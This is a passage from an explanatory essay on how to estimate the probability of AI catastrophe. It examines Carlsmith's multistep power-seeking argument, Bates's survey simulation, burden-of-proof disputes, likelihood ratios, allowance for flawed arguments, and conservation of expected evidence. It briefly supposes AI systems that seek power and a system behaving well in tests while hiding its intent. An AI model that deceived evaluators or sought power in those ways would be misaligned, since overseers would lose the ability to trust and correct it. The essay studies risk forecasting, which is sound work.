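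Carlsmith had little confidence in his result. When he put pessimistic and optimistic numbers into the steps, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that more than doubled the published figure, to over 10%. Rohin Shah reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he filled in the six steps before looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%, which he later moved to about 4%. That is close to Carlsmith's published figure, but the other reviewers' totals ran from one in five million to over 77%, so using the same steps doesn't guarantee agreement.

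#### Do long chains make the risk look too small?

Estimates that multiply the probabilities of several steps can come out too low, an error that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, has called the multiple-stage fallacy. One reason is that most people hesitate to give a step a probability of 98% even when they should. If someone never goes above 90%, the total can't exceed about 53% for a six-step argument or 35% for a ten-step one, however good the arguments are. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. A world in which misaligned AI has done a trillion dollars of damage is much worse than ours, and a forecaster who is still half thinking of ours will give the next step too low a probability.

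The chain also leaves out other routes to the same disaster. Carlsmith accepts this and calls his figure a lower bound, since systems might seek power without all the properties in his first step, or somebody might build them out of curiosity without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for these cases. Nate Soares thinks the mistake is larger, and that many separate things could each lead to catastrophe. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that the steps are framed around whether people will avoid a catastrophe, when they could be framed around whether people will reach a situation in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Reaching that situation may take a series of successes, and multiplying their probabilities would then raise the estimate of risk instead of lowering it.

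Someone who answers 50% to every question will reach very different estimates depending on how the argument is framed, even though their ignorance is the same. If catastrophe needs six things to go wrong, their estimate of catastrophe is 0.5^6, or 1.6%. If safety needs six things to go right, it is 98.4%.

In the discussion of the draft report, Carlsmith replies that refusing to divide a claim into steps is also risky, because it can hide how many things have to be true. He also tried a shorter version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 4.6%. This is a weak test, because he chose the three numbers after thinking about the six for a long time, and he says he tried to keep all his versions consistent. A better test would give the long version to some people and the short version to others.

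#### Or too large?

The opposite objection is that forecasters give each step too high a probability. Just as people are reluctant to go above 90%, they tend to give an unfamiliar claim they are unsure of 30% or 40%, when the right answer might be 1% or less. Replacing just one of Carlsmith's six estimates, the 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems, with Thorstad's 0.1% lowers the total from 5% to about 0.013%.

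Carlsmith has some sympathy with this. He says the story feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and that specific visions of the future are generally wrong, often for reasons nobody discussed at the time. He also says most of the people he talks to about AI risk are in his circle because they worry about it. He tried to allow for both points in his numbers but doesn't claim to have done it well.

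The objections don't cancel out, because someone might make both mistakes on different steps, and there's no reason to expect the errors to be the same size. The table is probably most useful for finding where two people disagree. It showed that Carlsmith and Thorstad should be arguing about how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people could correct the failures, but not which of them was right.

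### Bates's low-risk worlds

Alex Bates (2022), in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that estimates like Carlsmith's go wrong by using a single number for each step. Bates, whose background is in health economics, surveyed 42 people from the communities that discuss AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts to some degree. He changed Carlsmith's steps slightly by assuming that somebody invents human-level AI, setting no deadline, and excluding cases in which people deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers to his six questions gives 18.7%.

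Bates then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to estimate the chance that humans are alone in the universe. For each of the six questions, a computer picks one respondent's answer at random, then it multiplies the six answers together. He repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. His summary figure for all the runs was 1.6%.

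The lopsided shape comes from the multiplication. Four answers of 60% followed by one of 10% give about 1.3%. A high answer on the last step can't repair this, because even 100% only leaves the product where it was. A single low answer therefore drags a run down, and the more steps there are, the more chances there are of drawing one. Bates concludes that we more probably than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. (With only the experts' answers, or with an adjusted version of the numbers from Carlsmith and his reviewers, the share of runs below 3% fell to between 35% and 40%.)

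Several readers criticized the 1.6% estimate in comments on the forum version of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Bates had turned each run's probability into odds and taken the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. This is a reasonable way to combine several people's forecasts of the same event, but a bad way to work out one's own credence when there are several ways the world might be. One reader gives the example of a bet whose chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The overall chance of winning is 25%, so if the bet pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, it makes an average profit of $5. The geometric mean of the odds gives a chance of about 9%, which would imply an average loss of $11.

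Another reader found a simpler problem. In Bates's results, 7.6% of the runs had a risk above 35%. Those runs alone add at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall probability, so it must be higher than 1.6%.

The ordinary average of the runs is 9.65%. When a reader asked Bates to multiply the ordinary averages of the answers to each question, he got nearly the same figure, 9.74%. This is expected, because when the steps are drawn independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages. So spreading the uncertainty over the steps didn't lower the average risk. The original 18.7% was higher because Bates had used geometric means of odds for the individual questions too. His three totals come from the same survey and differ only in the method of averaging.

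Bates replied that he wasn't strongly attached to the geometric mean and that his main point was the distribution. He compares AI to a house in a district where a bad electrician did some of the wiring. The house has either a 1% or a 50% chance of burning down each year, and the owner's best move is to find out who wired it rather than prepare for a middling risk. This is sensible advice, but the survey doesn't show which levels of risk are actually possible for AI. As one commenter pointed out, Bates's method would give the same result if everyone answered 50% because they thought the outcome was a pure toss-up, or because they thought AI was either very safe or very dangerous and couldn't tell which. His distribution shows how much his respondents disagree, and he would need a further argument to turn that into a distribution of possible worlds.

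Another problem is that the draws are independent, which Bates himself lists as a serious weakness. If half the respondents gave 10% to each of two steps and the other half gave 90% to each, multiplying answers drawn at random would produce an average of 25%. Multiplying each person's own two answers would produce 1% for the optimists and 81% for the pessimists, an average of 41%. Real respondents are less consistent than that, but people who are optimistic about one step are often optimistic about the next, and to that extent the random mixing makes the risk look too low.

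Bates is right that one confident low answer matters more in a chain than one confident high answer, but his result is not a good reason to start at 1.6%.

### Who has to make the argument?

Possible starting points vary widely, so people are tempted to settle the matter by assigning a burden of proof. David Thorstad thinks the burden falls on those who want to give an initially implausible claim a "nontrivial" probability. He says they should reach that probability through extensive argument, and he accuses some defenders of longtermism of just naming a figure like 1% and then pointing out how much is at stake.

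He would give a probability below 10^-100 to the prediction that all future people will spend their lives in bonds, listening to endless Christmas carols. Nobody needs evidence against this prediction, because anyone can invent any number of similar stories. The probabilities of incompatible stories can't add up to more than 100%, so most of them must be tiny. A rule that every story deserves at least 1% would push the total above 100% once someone had thought of 101 incompatible stories.

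This is a good argument against assigning a 1% probability without evidence. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* comes close to doing so when it claims that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify that figure, though evidence about the pace of AI progress might.

Thorstad's arithmetic does not by itself show that AI catastrophe is improbable. In a lottery with a million tickets, each ticket has a tiny chance of winning, but the chance that an odd-numbered ticket wins is 50%. Detailed stories about the future are like single tickets. "AI causes a catastrophe this century" is a broad claim that many different stories would make true, and counting rival stories doesn't tell us how many of them include a catastrophe. Thorstad mainly argues against a narrower view, that existential risk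 is very high now, will soon fall by a factor of ten thousand or more, and will then stay low for perhaps a million years. His argument is much stronger against that view, which combines several strong claims.

Richard Yetter-Chappell replies that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with. He finds some of Thorstad's assumptions extreme, including what he takes to be Thorstad's near-certainty that humans won't settle other star systems within the next two thousand years. He argues that someone who treats their own prior as the default and demands extensive argument from everybody else is "stacking the deck". He also objects that assigning a near-zero credence ignores model error, the possibility that the reasoning behind the credence is mistaken. Finally, he says Thorstad misread his 1% figure as an estimate he wanted readers to accept, when he was using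 it to illustrate that "probably false" doesn't mean "negligible".

Thorstad answers that he leaves his own probabilities out of academic papers because he hasn't argued for them well enough. When he calls a case inconclusive, he says, he means readers to judge for themselves how weak it is. That is a reasonable policy for a paper, but it means readers need an argument of their own to get from "inconclusive" to "negligible".

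Both men are partly right, but a burden of proof is poorly suited to choosing a starting probability. Courts need one because they have to reach a verdict. A forecaster can report 0.01% or 3%, and should explain where either number came from. The explanation can be short for a claim about compulsory Christmas carols. It should be longer for AI catastrophe, whichever number the forecaster chooses, because informed people have given detailed arguments and still disagree.

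The starting probability also determines how much evidence "extensive argument" has to provide. To reach 10%, a person who starts at 1% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11, while a person who starts at one in a million needs a ratio of about 111,000. Two readers could therefore agree on the strength of an argument and still disagree about whether the danger is negligible.

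## How far an argument should move the probability

Someone who reads an argument for AI catastrophe may not learn any new facts. A reader of Carlsmith's report might already know that companies want AI systems that can make plans, that such systems would earn a lot of money, and that power helps with almost any plan. A perfect reasoner who knew these facts would already have drawn Carlsmith's conclusion from them, so reading the report wouldn't change their credence. Ordinary people do change their minds when they read arguments, which raises the question of what they are learning and how far it should move their credence.

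### Mercury's orbit and old evidence

Philosophers of science met this puzzle in Einstein's work. In 1915 he argued for his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained a slow rotation of Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't fully account for. Astronomers had known about the rotation for more than half a century. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that, by the usual arithmetic, this old fact shouldn't have helped Einstein at all. If someone is already certain of the evidence, its probability is 1 whether the theory is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Yet physicists count the explanation of Mercury's orbit among the best early reasons to believe the theory.

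Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, blames the assumption that a rational person already knows every logical consequence of their beliefs. Without that assumption, Einstein did learn something in 1915, namely that his theory implied the rotation. Garber thinks the assumption is absurd in any case. In his view it's no more irrational not to know the smallest prime number above a million than not to know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. (Not everyone accepts that there was a puzzle. Jefferys, in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, says Glymour's argument contains an elementary error.)

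Garber showed that learning a logical fact can raise someone's credence in a theory, but not when it must. *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (2014) gives conditions under which it must, and they can also be used to work out how much. The method is to imagine how likely the evidence would have seemed to someone who didn't yet know it. Suppose a physicist thinks there is a 20% chance that the new theory will turn out to imply the rotation. If it doesn't, the rotation is only 10% likely even if the theory is true. The theory then makes the rotation 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 10%, or 28%, likely. Once the physicist has done the calculation and found that the theory implies it, that figure rises to 100%, and the odds on the theory go up by a factor of 1/0.28, or about 3.6. (This assumes that the theory is no more likely to imply the rotation if it is true than if it is false.)

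If the physicist had designed the theory to produce the rotation, the figure would have been 100% from the start and the factor would be 1. Similarly, someone who designs a theory of AI danger to fit incidents that have already happened can't count those incidents in its favour. A reader who had already worked out Carlsmith's argument for themselves should hardly change their estimate when they see it in print.

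The argument for AI catastrophe gives a reader weaker evidence than Einstein's calculation, which anyone with enough training can check. Nobody can check in the same way that a handful of facts about companies and planning systems leads to catastrophe. The reader learns only that intelligent people have found a plausible route to disaster and that their critics haven't refuted it.

### What a good case is worth

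The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford grade everyday arguments by how much they should change the probability a listener gives the conclusion. For example, "nobody has found any side effects" is a weak argument for a drug's safety after one small trial and a strong one after fifty careful trials. A forecaster can grade an argument for AI catastrophe the same way. The evidence is that an argument this good exists and has survived criticism, and the forecaster should ask how likely that would be if the risk were real, and how likely if it weren't.

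The likelihood ratio needed depends on where the forecaster starts and ends:

| Starting probability | Ratio needed to reach 10% | To reach 50% | To reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 111 | 999 | about 9,000 |
| 1% | 11 | 99 | 891 |
| 5% | 2.1 | 19 | 171 |

If two people start at a 0.1% probability of catastrophe and the arguments move one to 10% and the other to 90%, both think the arguments are strong. Measured by how much the arguments multiply the odds, the second person thinks they are 81 times as strong as the first does. Another story about how AI could go wrong is unlikely to persuade the first person, who already accepted many such stories to reach 10%.

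Suppose that a case this good would exist with probability 0.9 if the risk were real and 0.3 if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is then 3, which raises a prior of 0.1% to 0.3%, and a prior of 5% to about 14%. To get from 0.1% to 10% on the argument alone, a forecaster would have to lower the 0.3 to about 0.008. That would mean fewer than one in a hundred imaginary dangers of this kind would have such a good case made for them, which seems far too few.

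With the same numbers, if the most capable advocates had worked for years and produced nothing persuasive, the ratio would be 0.1/0.7, or one seventh, and a forecaster at 5% should drop to about 0.7%. Someone who has read the best work on the subject and found it weak therefore has a reason to go lower, but someone who has read only one weak essay has learned almost nothing and should stay near their starting probability.

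A danger can also be real without the catastrophe happening, because people may act on the warning. Suppose a good argument raises someone's credence that the danger is real from 5% to 14%, and they expect people to avert half of all real dangers. Their credence that the catastrophe will happen then rises from 2.5% to 7%.

#### How hard did the critics try?

Surviving criticism is stronger evidence that an argument is sound if the critics were likely to find any flaw. If they would have found a fatal flaw 90% of the time, the argument's survival multiplies the odds that it is sound by 10, compared with 1.4 if they would have found it only 30% of the time.

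Physicists have a similar problem with theories they can't test. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2013), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, ask when scientists' failure to find an alternative to a theory confirms that theory. The failure could mean that few alternatives exist, or that the scientists didn't look very hard. van Basshuysen, in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, objects that their proof begs the question, because it can convince only people who already believe that a theory can gain support without observations. Even someone who sides with Dawid and colleagues needs to know how thorough the search for alternatives was.

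The search for flaws in the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe has been uneven. Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that scepticism about the risk has had plenty of media coverage but little rigorous treatment. The argument may therefore have survived many criticisms, few of them strong.

### Fifty attempts to make a case

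In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere (2023) considers the risk important but distrusts estimates such as 80% by 2070, partly because a selection effect shapes which arguments people discover and pass on. People who find AI catastrophe plausible may spend years working on the case for it, while those who find it silly usually move on to something else, so their objections never get beyond a first reaction. A newcomer who compares the two sides will therefore find the worried side better prepared, whichever side is right.

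When people make many attempts at a persuasive case and publicize the best, even an impressive argument can be nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose an attempt succeeds 20% of the time if the risk is real and 5% of the time if it isn't. A success from a single attempt then has a likelihood ratio of 4. Now suppose people make fifty independent attempts and publicize the best. At least one is almost certain to succeed if the risk is real, but there is also a 92% chance that at least one succeeds if it isn't. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.08, which would raise a forecaster's probability from 5% to only 5.4%.

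Someone who could see all fifty attempts would do better to count the successes, since they should expect about ten if the risk is real and two or three if it isn't. But people rarely publish the arguments that didn't work.

Selection can weaken an argument as evidence of danger without making it evidence of safety. Reassuring arguments are also subject to selection, because AI companies have money to spend on looking for them and most people would rather believe them. A forecaster who discounts only the frightening arguments for this reason is also being selective.

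### Five arguments or one?

If five independent arguments each have a likelihood ratio of 3, their combined ratio is 3⁵, or 243. A forecaster who started at 0.1% should then move to almost 20%, and one who started at 5% should move to 93%. If the five restate one argument, the combined ratio is still 3, and the forecaster who started at 0.1% should move only to 0.3%.

Most sets of arguments about AI fall somewhere in between, because they share assumptions, such as that advanced systems will pursue goals of their own. Even a small chance of a shared mistake greatly reduces their combined weight. If there's a 10% chance that one mistaken assumption would make all five arguments look convincing whether or not the risk is real, the combined ratio falls from 243 to about 6.

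Zoellner, in *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, takes almost the strictest view possible. He ignores long lists of separate claims and treats most of what remains as versions of one argument, that artificial general intelligence will be powerful and powerful systems can do unpredictable things. He gives these versions a combined likelihood ratio of 2 and says this moves him from 13% to 30%. The 30% is a small arithmetic error, since doubling odds of 13 to 87 gives odds of 26 to 87, or about 0.30, which is a probability of 23%. The 13% comes from a prediction market, and he admits he is assuming that nobody betting there had heard the argument. If they had, the market price already reflects it and he shouldn't move at all.

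One reader of Zoellner's post agrees that the arguments for doom are incomplete or bad, but thinks the arguments for survival are equally so. This objection to his method is fair, because throwing out the weak arguments on both sides leaves everyone at their starting probability, and Zoellner ends low mainly because he starts low. The reader starts at about 50%, for lack of evidence either way. A forecaster who finds that figure arbitrary should also consider whether 13% is better justified.

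### Long chains and arguments nobody can check

Zoellner thinks a good argument should fit into a sentence or two, because each extra claim is another chance to be wrong. Another reader replies that length depends largely on how much the speaker and listener already agree on, and that many details only explain the argument. A third answers that a necessary premise counts even if nobody states it. They can all be partly right. A forecaster should count the premises the conclusion needs, regardless of how many sentences the argument takes.

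If an argument needs ten steps, each has a 95% chance of being sound, and the errors are independent, the whole argument has about a 60% chance of being sound. Carlsmith instead multiplied the probabilities of a series of events, all of which must happen for catastrophe to occur in the way he described. An unsound step in an argument only removes that argument's support for its conclusion, which could still be true for other reasons.

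Sempere worries that long chains of reasoning rely on imperfect concepts. "Power", for example, might mean access to more computers in one step and control over governments in another. Each step can then look sound even though the whole argument fails, and rating the steps separately won't reveal the problem.

Many readers can't tell whether a long argument is sound, and they may know this about themselves. Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) discusses such readers. A friend of his in business had complained that he couldn't find people to hire with the basic skill of believing arguments, by which he meant accepting a conclusion, however unpopular or inconvenient, when there is a valid argument for it. Alexander thinks that lacking this skill can be sensible. Someone might read a book claiming that historians have the ancient world's dates wrong by centuries and find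 it completely convincing, then read a rebuttal and find that completely convincing too. They would learn that feeling convinced is a poor guide to the truth, at least in ancient history. Alexander uses "epistemic learned helplessness" to mean no longer being persuaded by such arguments.

Suppose a reader finds 90% of sound arguments convincing, and 80% of unsound ones. Being convinced then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.125, so a reader who starts at 5% should end at about 5.6%. Readers could estimate how often unsound arguments convince them by trying arguments on settled questions in unfamiliar fields and then looking up the answers. Tyler Cowen has given a related warning about arguing oneself into worry.

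Ignoring arguments that are hard to check has limits as a policy. Someone who can't judge the arguments for danger probably can't judge the arguments for safety either, so they should stay at their starting probability, which may be well above zero, or ask what people with better judgment think. And if everyone ignored such arguments, nobody would prepare for a new kind of danger until it had done some damage.

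### "My name is Mark Xu"

In *strong evidence is common*, Xu argues that people meet evidence with a likelihood ratio far above 111 every day. When he tells someone his name, they would probably accept a bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence says "Mark Xu". Before he spoke, the odds that a stranger had that name were at best 1 to 1,000,000, so his statement had a likelihood ratio of about 20 million. A Wikipedia page naming a country's capital and a person's statement that they can juggle are also very strong evidence. Xu thinks working through the formula explicitly may bias people towards middling probabilities, because enormous ratios look unreasonable when written down.

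Xu is right about names because people with other names hardly ever introduce themselves as Mark Xu. His readers' objections mostly concern cases where a false statement would be more common. One reader would have suspected a joke if he had introduced himself as Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, although that name is also very unlikely in advance. Another imagines that one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfect forged licence. Looking at a licence, however many times, could then never make you more than 99.9% sure of someone's name, because the thief's licence is identical to a real one.

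In the parody *Weak Evidence is Common*, someone asks the narrator whether he is evil, and he says no. His answer has a likelihood ratio of less than 2, because an evil person would probably say no as well. An AI company's general assurance that its product is safe is about equally weak evidence.

As evidence, an essay arguing for AI catastrophe is probably closer to someone denying that they are evil than to someone stating their name. Intelligent, sincere people also write persuasive essays about dangers that aren't real. Xu's point shows that a ratio of 111 is possible, but for AI, such a ratio seems more likely to come from an observation we would almost never make if the technology were harmless than from another essay.

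### If the argument itself is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, have a direct way to allow for mistakes. When an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the result is really the probability of catastrophe if the calculation is sound. To get the probability that matters, a reader also has to consider what happens if it isn't:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

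Here X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability that the catastrophe happens if the argument is sound.

Suppose an argument implies a 50% chance of AI catastrophe. A reader thinks it has a 20% chance of being sound, and would put the risk at 0.1% if it weren't. Their credence should be

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 0.1% ≈ 10%

Nearly all of this comes from the first term. If the reader gives the argument only a 5% chance of being sound, the probability drops to 2.6%. A person can therefore believe an argument is probably wrong and still reach an alarming probability because of it.

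#### Very low estimates

Ord and colleagues focused mainly on estimates that look reassuringly small. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and that, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

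Assuming that only one argument in a thousand is flawed is generous. The paper cites an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. About 1% to 2% of drug doses in hospitals are wrong, even though a mistake can kill someone. Experts can also overlook important factors. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model ignored a reaction involving lithium-7.

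The paper's main test case is the fear that a particle collider could destroy the Earth. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York used an argument of about 30 steps to put the chance of its producing a dangerous particle below two in a billion per year. If each step had just a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, far larger than the risk it was meant to measure. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the case for safety. It relied partly on the Earth's having survived natural collisions for billions of years, but nobody could be around to observe an Earth that hadn't. They repaired the argument and got an even lower figure, below one in a trillion per year, which shows that a flaw in an argument for safety doesn't necessarily mean the danger is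 greater.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, co-author of a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. No human argument is reliable enough to justify such a number as an overall credence. As the paper points out, the upper limit on the risk has to come mostly from the chance that the safety assessment is wrong.

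The formula has a similar effect on Thorstad's estimate of a one in five million chance of AI catastrophe. If there is a 1% chance that his reasoning is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is, the total is about one in 10,000, or 500 times higher. With the same 1% chance of error, he could keep the total near one in five million only by putting the chance of catastrophe at about one in 50,000 or less if his reasoning is flawed.

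#### Very high estimates

Ord and colleagues note that the effect is symmetric, so allowing for a flawed argument lowers very high estimates as well as raising very low ones. Roman Yampolskiy has put the probability of doom at 99.99%. If his argument has a 90% chance of being sound, in which case doom is certain, and the risk is 20% otherwise, the total is 92%. Justifying 99.99% this way is almost impossible, because it would require nearly perfect confidence in an argument about something nobody has seen.

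Doubt about an argument moves an estimate towards P(X|not A), the probability the forecaster would give if the argument failed. This is the hardest number to choose, and Ord and colleagues admit that hardly anyone knows what to put for the collider. For AI, a better choice is the credence the forecaster would hold without the argument, based on their starting probability and any other arguments they accept. The failure of one argument doesn't justify a sceptic in choosing zero or a worried person in choosing 50%. Forecasters also have to avoid counting the same doubt twice. Someone who put the chance of seeing a good case for an unreal risk at 0.3, because good-looking arguments often have hidden flaws, has already allowed for those flaws.

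One objection is that this reasoning would forbid every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two risks cancel. People have proposed mechanisms by which AI could cause a catastrophe, so this reply gives no reason to dismiss the risk from AI. Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value, the one in a billion estimate would still rise to about one in ten million.

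#### Arguments that cover for each other

Having several arguments helps if they can fail separately. For black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, Mangano and Steven Giddings gave three arguments, each covering a case in which the earlier ones fail. The black holes should evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and natural collisions would already have shown that charged ones are harmless. If they were stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

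If two independent arguments for AI catastrophe each have a 20% chance of being sound, there is a 36% chance that at least one is. Suppose the probability of catastrophe should be 50% if at least one is sound and 0.1% otherwise. The second argument then raises the total from about 10% to 18%. If both arguments depend on the same doubtful premise about AI systems having goals, the total may stay close to 10%. A commenter on Zoellner's post offers some routes to catastrophe that don't need that premise, such as a person using AI to develop a biological virus. Those routes add more to the case than another essay on power-seeking would, but a forecaster asked only about AI systems acting on their own has to leave them out.

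### If good forecasters aren't persuaded

Many superforecasters, people selected for excellent records on short-range questions, have heard the case for AI catastrophe and remained unpersuaded. This is only weak evidence against the case if a sound argument would probably have left them unpersuaded too. Suppose a careful forecaster would remain unpersuaded 95% of the time if the argument were unsound and, because the argument is long and its conclusion is strange, 60% of the time if it were sound. The likelihood ratio is then 0.60/0.95, or 0.63, which lowers a 10% credence that the argument is sound to about 6.6%. Persuading the same forecaster would have been much stronger evidence, with a ratio of 0.40/0.05, or 8, and would have raised the credence to 47%.

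The numbers depend on who the forecasters are. If researchers choose forecasters for their scepticism, those forecasters will probably remain unpersuaded whether or not the argument is sound, so the ratio is close to 1. Skill at predicting elections a few months ahead may also not help much with spotting a flaw in an argument about the next 80 years. But superforecasters have less to lose by changing their minds than someone whose career is in AI risk or AI development, which is some reason to take their judgment seriously even on an unfamiliar subject.

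The problem of shared assumptions also applies to a group of unpersuaded forecasters. Treating twenty of them as independent would mean multiplying the odds by 0.63 twenty times, which divides them by about 10,000. If the forecasters all read the same report and all distrust dramatic predictions, their twenty verdicts may provide little more evidence than one.

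## Checking an estimate against what you expect to learn

A forecaster can test an estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe now by asking what they might learn over the next few years, and what probability they would give after learning it. If the average of those future estimates, weighted by how likely each one is, doesn't equal today's estimate, at least one of the numbers is wrong.

### Why the average can't move

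Suppose a forecaster will soon find out whether some event E has happened. Let H be the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe. H can be true along with E or true without it, so

P(H) = P(H|E) P(E) + P(H|not E) P(not E)

P(H|E) is the credence the forecaster will have in H if E happens. Their credence now (the left-hand side) therefore equals the average of their two possible future credences, weighted by how likely each one is (the right-hand side). Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. If seeing E would raise the forecaster's credence, not seeing E must lower it, and a likely small rise must be balanced by an unlikely large fall. Yudkowsky concludes that people can seek evidence only to test a theory, not to confirm it.

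His example of people breaking the rule is the 17th-century witch trials, as the priest Friedrich Spee described them in 1631. A wicked life proved that the accused was guilty, but so did a good life, because witches supposedly pretended to be virtuous. Both fear and calm in prison were taken as signs of guilt.

Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone in 2018 say, roughly, that he would treat observations as reasons to worry about AI, but accept only theoretical arguments as reasons for comfort. A forecaster might similarly become more worried when an AI system misbehaves in a test, and also when it behaves well, since it might be hiding something. At least one of those reactions is a mistake. Good behaviour may be very weak evidence of safety if a deceptive system would behave well too, but it can't be evidence of danger if bad behaviour is too. Sceptics can make the same mistake by treating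 a quiet year as proof that AI is safe and a serious incident as proof that people catch problems in time.

### How far a credence can rise

The rule also limits how much more worried anyone can expect to become. Let p be a forecaster's credence now, and q the chance that it will ever reach x times p. Imagine that the forecaster stops updating the moment it does. Their average final credence is then at least q × xp, because all the other futures add zero or more. That average has to equal p, so

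q × xp ≤ p, and therefore q ≤ 1/x

A forecaster should assign at most a 50% chance that their credence will ever double and at most a 10% chance that it will ever rise tenfold. The mathematician Jean Ville proved a general version of this in 1939. The chance is usually below the limit, because it reaches the limit only if the credence drops to zero whenever it doesn't rise that far. If a forecaster at 5% expects either to reach 10% or to settle at 3%, the chance of reaching 10% is 2 in 7, or about 29%.

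### Carlsmith's numbers

In his 2023 essay on how beliefs about AI risk should change, Carlsmith imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, at that time a hypothetical future model, will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their probability of doom should already be

80% × 50% + 20% × 10% = 42%

If asked for the probability of AI catastrophe, some people might say 10% because a distant GPT-6 doesn't frighten them yet. Carlsmith thinks many people make the mistake of accepting in the abstract that AI will improve a great deal, then becoming much more worried when it does.

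He uses a bet to show what is wrong with this. Before the release, someone thinks that doom would be only 20% likely even if GPT-6 turned out scary smart. They agree that, in that case, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 if doom comes. The ticket would be worth $20 to them, so this looks like a $10 profit. Then the model arrives, their estimate jumps to 50%, and they have to sell for $30 something they now value at $50. (Carlsmith sets aside the problem of collecting on a bet about doom.)

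His own 5% estimate from 2021 failed a similar test. He gave the relevant kind of AI a 65% chance of being developed, so the estimate implied that he would be about 92% confident of safety once it existed. But when he imagined facing machines that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more frightened than that. If he had expected to put the risk at 30% by then, for example, his overall estimate should have been at least 65% × 30%, or about 20%.

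This check only makes sense if the future fear deserves trust. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that once on board they will think a crash is likely, but they shouldn't raise their estimate today. Carlsmith mostly trusts his later self, who will have more information, and says he should trust that self equally if it turns out to be calmer. A forecaster who suspects that an impressive demonstration would scare them too much can discount that reaction, but they should choose the discount beforehand and also apply it to impressive demonstrations of safety.

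The smaller someone's estimate is, the less likely they should think it is to ever reach a given higher level. In 2021, Thorstad gave an estimate of one in five million, or 0.00002%. Reaching 0.2% would be a 10,000-fold rise, so anyone who holds that estimate should see at most a 0.01% chance of it ever rising that far. They should see at most a one in 50,000 chance of it ever reaching 1%. If they thought it more likely than not that GPT-6 would be as impressive as it turned out to be, its arrival can't double their estimate.

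Carlsmith also imagines someone who keeps their estimate below 0.1% because no leading scientific journal has published the case for doom. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that one will do so within ten years, and that such a paper would raise their estimate above 1%. That possibility alone contributes more than 10% × 1%, or 0.1%, so their estimate should already be above 0.1%.

A sceptic who is certain that nothing will ever worry them passes all of these tests, and so does someone equally certain that nothing will ever reassure them. The tests only detect estimates that conflict with one another, but many people who give a tiny probability of doom would probably not also say that they have almost no chance of changing their mind.

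#### Near-certainty of doom

For someone nearly certain of doom, the same limit applies to the probability of avoiding it. Yampolskiy's 99.99% estimate of doom leaves a 0.01% chance of avoiding it. If his estimate fell to 99%, that chance would be a hundred times larger, so he should think there is at most a 1% chance that his estimate will ever fall that far. The chance of it ever falling to 90% should be at most 0.1%. He would have to be at least 99.9% confident that no technical breakthrough, international agreement or error he finds in his own reasoning will ever lower his estimate to 90%.

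High estimates that are further from certainty leave much more room for expecting a later drop. A forecaster at 77%, about where Soares was in 2021, can give up to a 46% chance that their estimate will someday fall to 50% without contradicting themselves.

### Predictable changes of mind

Carlsmith points out that a rational forecaster can sometimes predict which way their estimate will move, though some people think conservation of expected evidence rules this out. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99% sure that they are about to become more confident. They will probably gain one percentage point, but there is a 1% chance that they will lose 99.

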